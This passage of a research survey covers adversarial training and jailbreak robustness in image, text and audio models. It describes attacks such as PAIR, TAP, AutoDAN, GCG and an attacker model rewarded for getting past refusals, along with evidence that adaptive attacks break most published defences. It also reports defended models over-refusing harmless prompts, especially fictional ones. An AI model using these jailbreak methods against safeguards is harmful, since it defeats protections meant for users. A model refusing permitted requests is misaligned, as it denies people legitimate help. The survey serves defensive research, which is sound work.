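Ordinary neural networks usually keep improving on new data during long training, or at least do not get much worse, but adversarially trained ones can get much worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) demonstrated this decline on four image collections in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate under attack fell to a low of 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The loss on the attacked training images kept falling throughout.

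The images were new but the attacks came from the same family, so the networks were losing protection even where adversarial training should work best. Stopping at the best moment gave standard PGD training about the same protection (43.2% error) as a newer method that researchers had considered a substantial advance (43.4%). For this comparison, Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the newer method's figure relied on the same kind of choice.

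*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the decline to networks memorising the labels of the training images. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that the decline appears when the permitted perturbations are large but not when they are small. The two findings may be related, since a strong attack can make an image so hard to classify that memorising it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. If so, widening the attack family could make the problem worse. Tramèr and Boneh's networks trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but only about 60% on new ones when the attacker could use either kind.

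It is unclear how much this matters for speech models. Alexos and colleagues trained adversarially for about 50 passes over only 6,600 recordings, enough to make memorisation a concern. Many recent methods for language models train much more briefly, in some cases for a few dozen steps. Either way, testing the model during training on a separate set of attacked recordings would show when protection starts to decline.

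### Training on several families at once

The obvious way to cover both hums and clicks is to search for both. If S₁ to S_n are the sets of permitted changes, the trainer can use whichever change does the most damage to each example:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\;\max_{\delta\in S_k} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Training one network against both faint noise and concentrated changes to photographs raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.1% against an attacker who could use either. The ceiling was 66.2%, the lower of the two scores Tramèr and Boneh got by training a separate network for each attack. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attack families. A later method, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), chooses among three kinds of change at each step of the search instead of running three searches and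 comparing the results. It reached 47.0% accuracy against all three, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches.

An attacker can also combine attack families. A network trained on both faint noise and small rotations was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could use a weaker version of each together. Training on a list of families also covers only the attacks someone thought to include. Three text-model studies from 2026 try to avoid such a list by using training to find varied attacks or by changing what the model learns from them.

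### An attacker that learns its own rewrites

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained one language model to attack another. The attacking model rewrites harmful requests, and its instructions contain no examples of jailbreaks. It earns a reward for each rewrite equal to

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

where S is high if the target gives a specific and convincing answer instead of refusing, and I is high if that answer still does what the original request asked. Multiplying the two means that the attacker gains nothing from a harmless rewrite that the target is happy to answer. The defending model, Llama-3.1-8B, then trains on refusals of the rewrites that worked, along with refusals of plain harmful requests and ordinary helpful answers.

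To test whether the learned attacks mattered, the researchers trained a second defender the same way on jailbreaks from PAIR, an existing attack in which a language model rewords a request after each refusal. The table gives harm scores from 0 to 1, averaged over two benchmarks. A refusal scores 0.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on learned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
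| Branching search over rewordings (TAP) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Evolved jailbreak templates (AutoDAN) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average score fell by 43.2% for CHASE and by 28.6% for the defender trained on PAIR. These figures understate the difference in transfer, because the second includes PAIR, the attack that defender was trained on. Over the other four attacks, the score fell by about 51% for CHASE and about 9% for the PAIR-trained defender. These results show that training on one attack leaves gaps and that training on varied attacks can narrow them.

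But the transfer has limits. The four attacks that CHASE made less effective all reword requests in ordinary language, as its own attacker does. Translation, which changes requests in a different way, became slightly more effective. CHASE also did relatively poorly against PAIR, which can respond to the defender's refusals.

CHASE refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. It answered 96% of those about the privacy of public figures and 8% of those set in games or stories. A general rating of its answers fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of ten. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals because most jailbreaks use fiction or role-play. But the refusals suggest that the defender learned to treat fictional framing as a sign of an attack, which would also explain much of the transfer. They give no refusal rates for the PAIR-trained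 defender, so CHASE may have done better partly because it was more reluctant to answer anything unusual.

The training data may have contributed to this. The researchers say it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but they also say it has three equal parts, only one of which is harmless. Over two further rounds of attack and defence, the reduction in the harm score grew to 66.1% and then 76.0%, but the researchers report over-refusal only for the first round.

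### Many internal shifts instead of one

In targeted latent adversarial training, each search pushes the model towards one prescribed harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training examples too alike, since real jailbreaks may lead a model to comply directly, play a role, write code or change language. (This is a different team from the one that filtered an audio jailbreak by frequency.)

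Their method searches for 64 perturbations together. It adds each one to the model's representations at layer 10, measures the average change that results at layer 20, and puts the 64 changes side by side as the columns c₁ to c₆₄ of a matrix C. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values, which satisfies

$$\|C\|_*\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{64}\|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only when the changes are all perpendicular to one another. Two changes of length 1, for example, have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore favours changes that are both large and different from one another, and it doesn't require anyone to specify a harmful answer.

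The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these perturbations. It also learns to answer perturbed harmless requests as the original model would. This removes the shortcut described earlier, because a perturbation no longer indicates that the model should refuse.

The table shows harm scores averaged over seven attacks, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and refusal rates for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

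| Model | Measure | Original | Targeted training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 5.58% | 21.51% | 12.48% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harm | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 9.97% | 38.44% | 19.52% |
| Mistral-7B | Harm | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 1.21% | 4.67% | 4.15% |

Target-free training did better than targeted training on both measures for all three models. The largest gains came on an attack that disguises requests as code, where targeted training had barely helped. On Qwen, the harm score for that attack was 23.34 originally, 19.87 after targeted training and 6.33 after target-free training.

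Refusals of harmless prompts still roughly doubled or more in every model. The true increase may be larger, because the training set included 1,000 other prompts from the same over-refusal benchmark. If the competing methods did not use such prompts in training, the comparison also favours the new method.

Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the perturbations. In their test, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 perturbations worked as well as the whole set, and both worked better than a single targeted one. So 512 perturbations are unnecessary, but the test does not separate the effect of variety from that of number, because it did not include a set of 64 similar perturbations for comparison.

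The method also adds the same shift at every position in the input, which is closer to the hum than to the click. A short burst of sound may strongly affect a few positions and barely affect the rest, so training on uniform shifts may not protect against it.

### Teaching the model to explain an attack

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the attacks and the labels used in training. Its method, ADVSAFE, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. An automated attacker first finds 1,000 jailbreaks that work on a strong teacher model. The teacher then writes an explanation of the harmful aim each one conceals, how the disguise works and why a refusal is right. A smaller model learns to reproduce the explanation followed by the refusal.

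Training a 7-billion-parameter model on jailbreaks paired with an explanation and a final refusal lowered its average attack success rate over four benchmarks from 66.70% to 6.66%. Training on the same jailbreaks with only the final refusals lowered it to 62.64%, and leaving out any one part of the explanation gave rates between 30% and 34%. In this experiment, the content of the training responses therefore mattered far more than exposure to the attacks.

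The researchers used GCG as an attack absent from the training. It adds a string of optimised, mostly meaningless text to a request, making it the closest text equivalent of a sound without words.

| Training | GCG success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.75% |
| SafePath (a short safety reminder before the reasoning) | 29.50% |
| ThinkSafe (the model's own safety reasoning) | 4.00% |
| Direct refusal | 3.75% |
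| ADVSAFE | 1.25% |

SafePath hardly changed the model. Its average success rate on the four ordinary benchmarks was 65.35%, close to the untrained model's 66.70%, and it had trained on fewer examples, for fewer passes and at a lower learning rate. Shen and colleagues present its result as a failure to generalise, but a defence that does not work on familiar requests cannot show much about transfer. Direct refusal is the more informative comparison, because it used no jailbreaks or explanations written by a teacher and still stopped most of the GCG attacks.

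The test was also fairly easy. The researchers prepared the GCG attacks on the untrained model and replayed them against the trained ones, and they ran the search for 50 steps, compared with the 500 its inventors used. Their own automated attacker, which revises its requests over several turns, had the highest success rate against ADVSAFE, at 18.00%. ADVSAFE had trained on that kind of attack, yet the attacker succeeded more often than unfamiliar attacks that could not adapt.

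Shen and colleagues do not report how often ADVSAFE refuses harmless requests. Its average score on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 64.73% to 65.17%, but such questions seldom sound dangerous, so the score is a poor measure of over-refusal.

### Why adaptive attacks are the decisive test

A test with a fixed list of attacks gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. The listed attacks usually worked against some earlier model, and an attacker facing a new defence has no reason to stay with them. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful bypass refutes a claim of safety, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An adaptive attack is designed to find the weaknesses that remain after training, including those that a fixed list or a masked gradient would conceal, but it does not prove safety either.

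In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted existing attack methods to 12 defences for text models, some of which involved training on attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. ALMGuard showed a similar reversal in audio when the attacker could account for its protective change.

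Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a large amount of computation and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails under these conditions may still deter someone with little time or skill, but it should not count as protection against unseen attacks in general.

### What is harder in audio

All three attempts to widen the family used text, where an attacker chooses among a finite number of tokens. Changing one token can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. A waveform is continuous for practical purposes, so an attacker with access to the model can adjust thousands of amplitude values slightly in the direction of the gradient. A defence that holds up against rewritten requests has not been tested against this kind of search. PGD suits audio because the trainer can use the same gradients,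 but the trainer also has to cover a much larger space of small changes.

Sound that travels through a room also reaches the microphone in a different form. If x is the speech, δ the perturbation, r the room's pattern of echoes and n the background noise, the microphone receives approximately

$$z=r*(x+\delta)+n$$

where the asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. Echoes may ruin a delicate perturbation, but they can also carry it outside the set that training covered. In the four-reading example, one echo at half strength would turn a click of total size 2 into a disturbance of total size 3. If the echo fell within the recording, and ignoring the echo of the speech itself, model B's score would drop from 0.5 to 0. A trainer who wants protection in real rooms has to search for perturbations that work across many patterns of echoes, which multiplies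 the computation.

Codecs, the programs that compress audio for calls and storage, discard detail and round the rest. A call that removes high frequencies might stop some attacks, such as the jailbreak of Qwen2-Audio that filtering nearly disabled. But an attacker who expects a particular codec can try to craft a perturbation that survives it. The rounding also makes the gradient useless for finding such perturbations unless the trainer substitutes a smooth approximation, and a weak search for attacks could easily make a model look safer than it is.

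Long recordings add a further difficulty because a trigger can occur anywhere in them. At 10-millisecond intervals, a 0.64-second segment has nearly 3,000 possible starting points in Whisper's 30-second window and about 360,000 in an hour of audio. Longer recordings also make each step of the search take more computation and give the attacker more audio to manipulate. Twelve seconds of noise were enough to weaken Rebellion considerably, and a voice assistant may have to listen for much longer.
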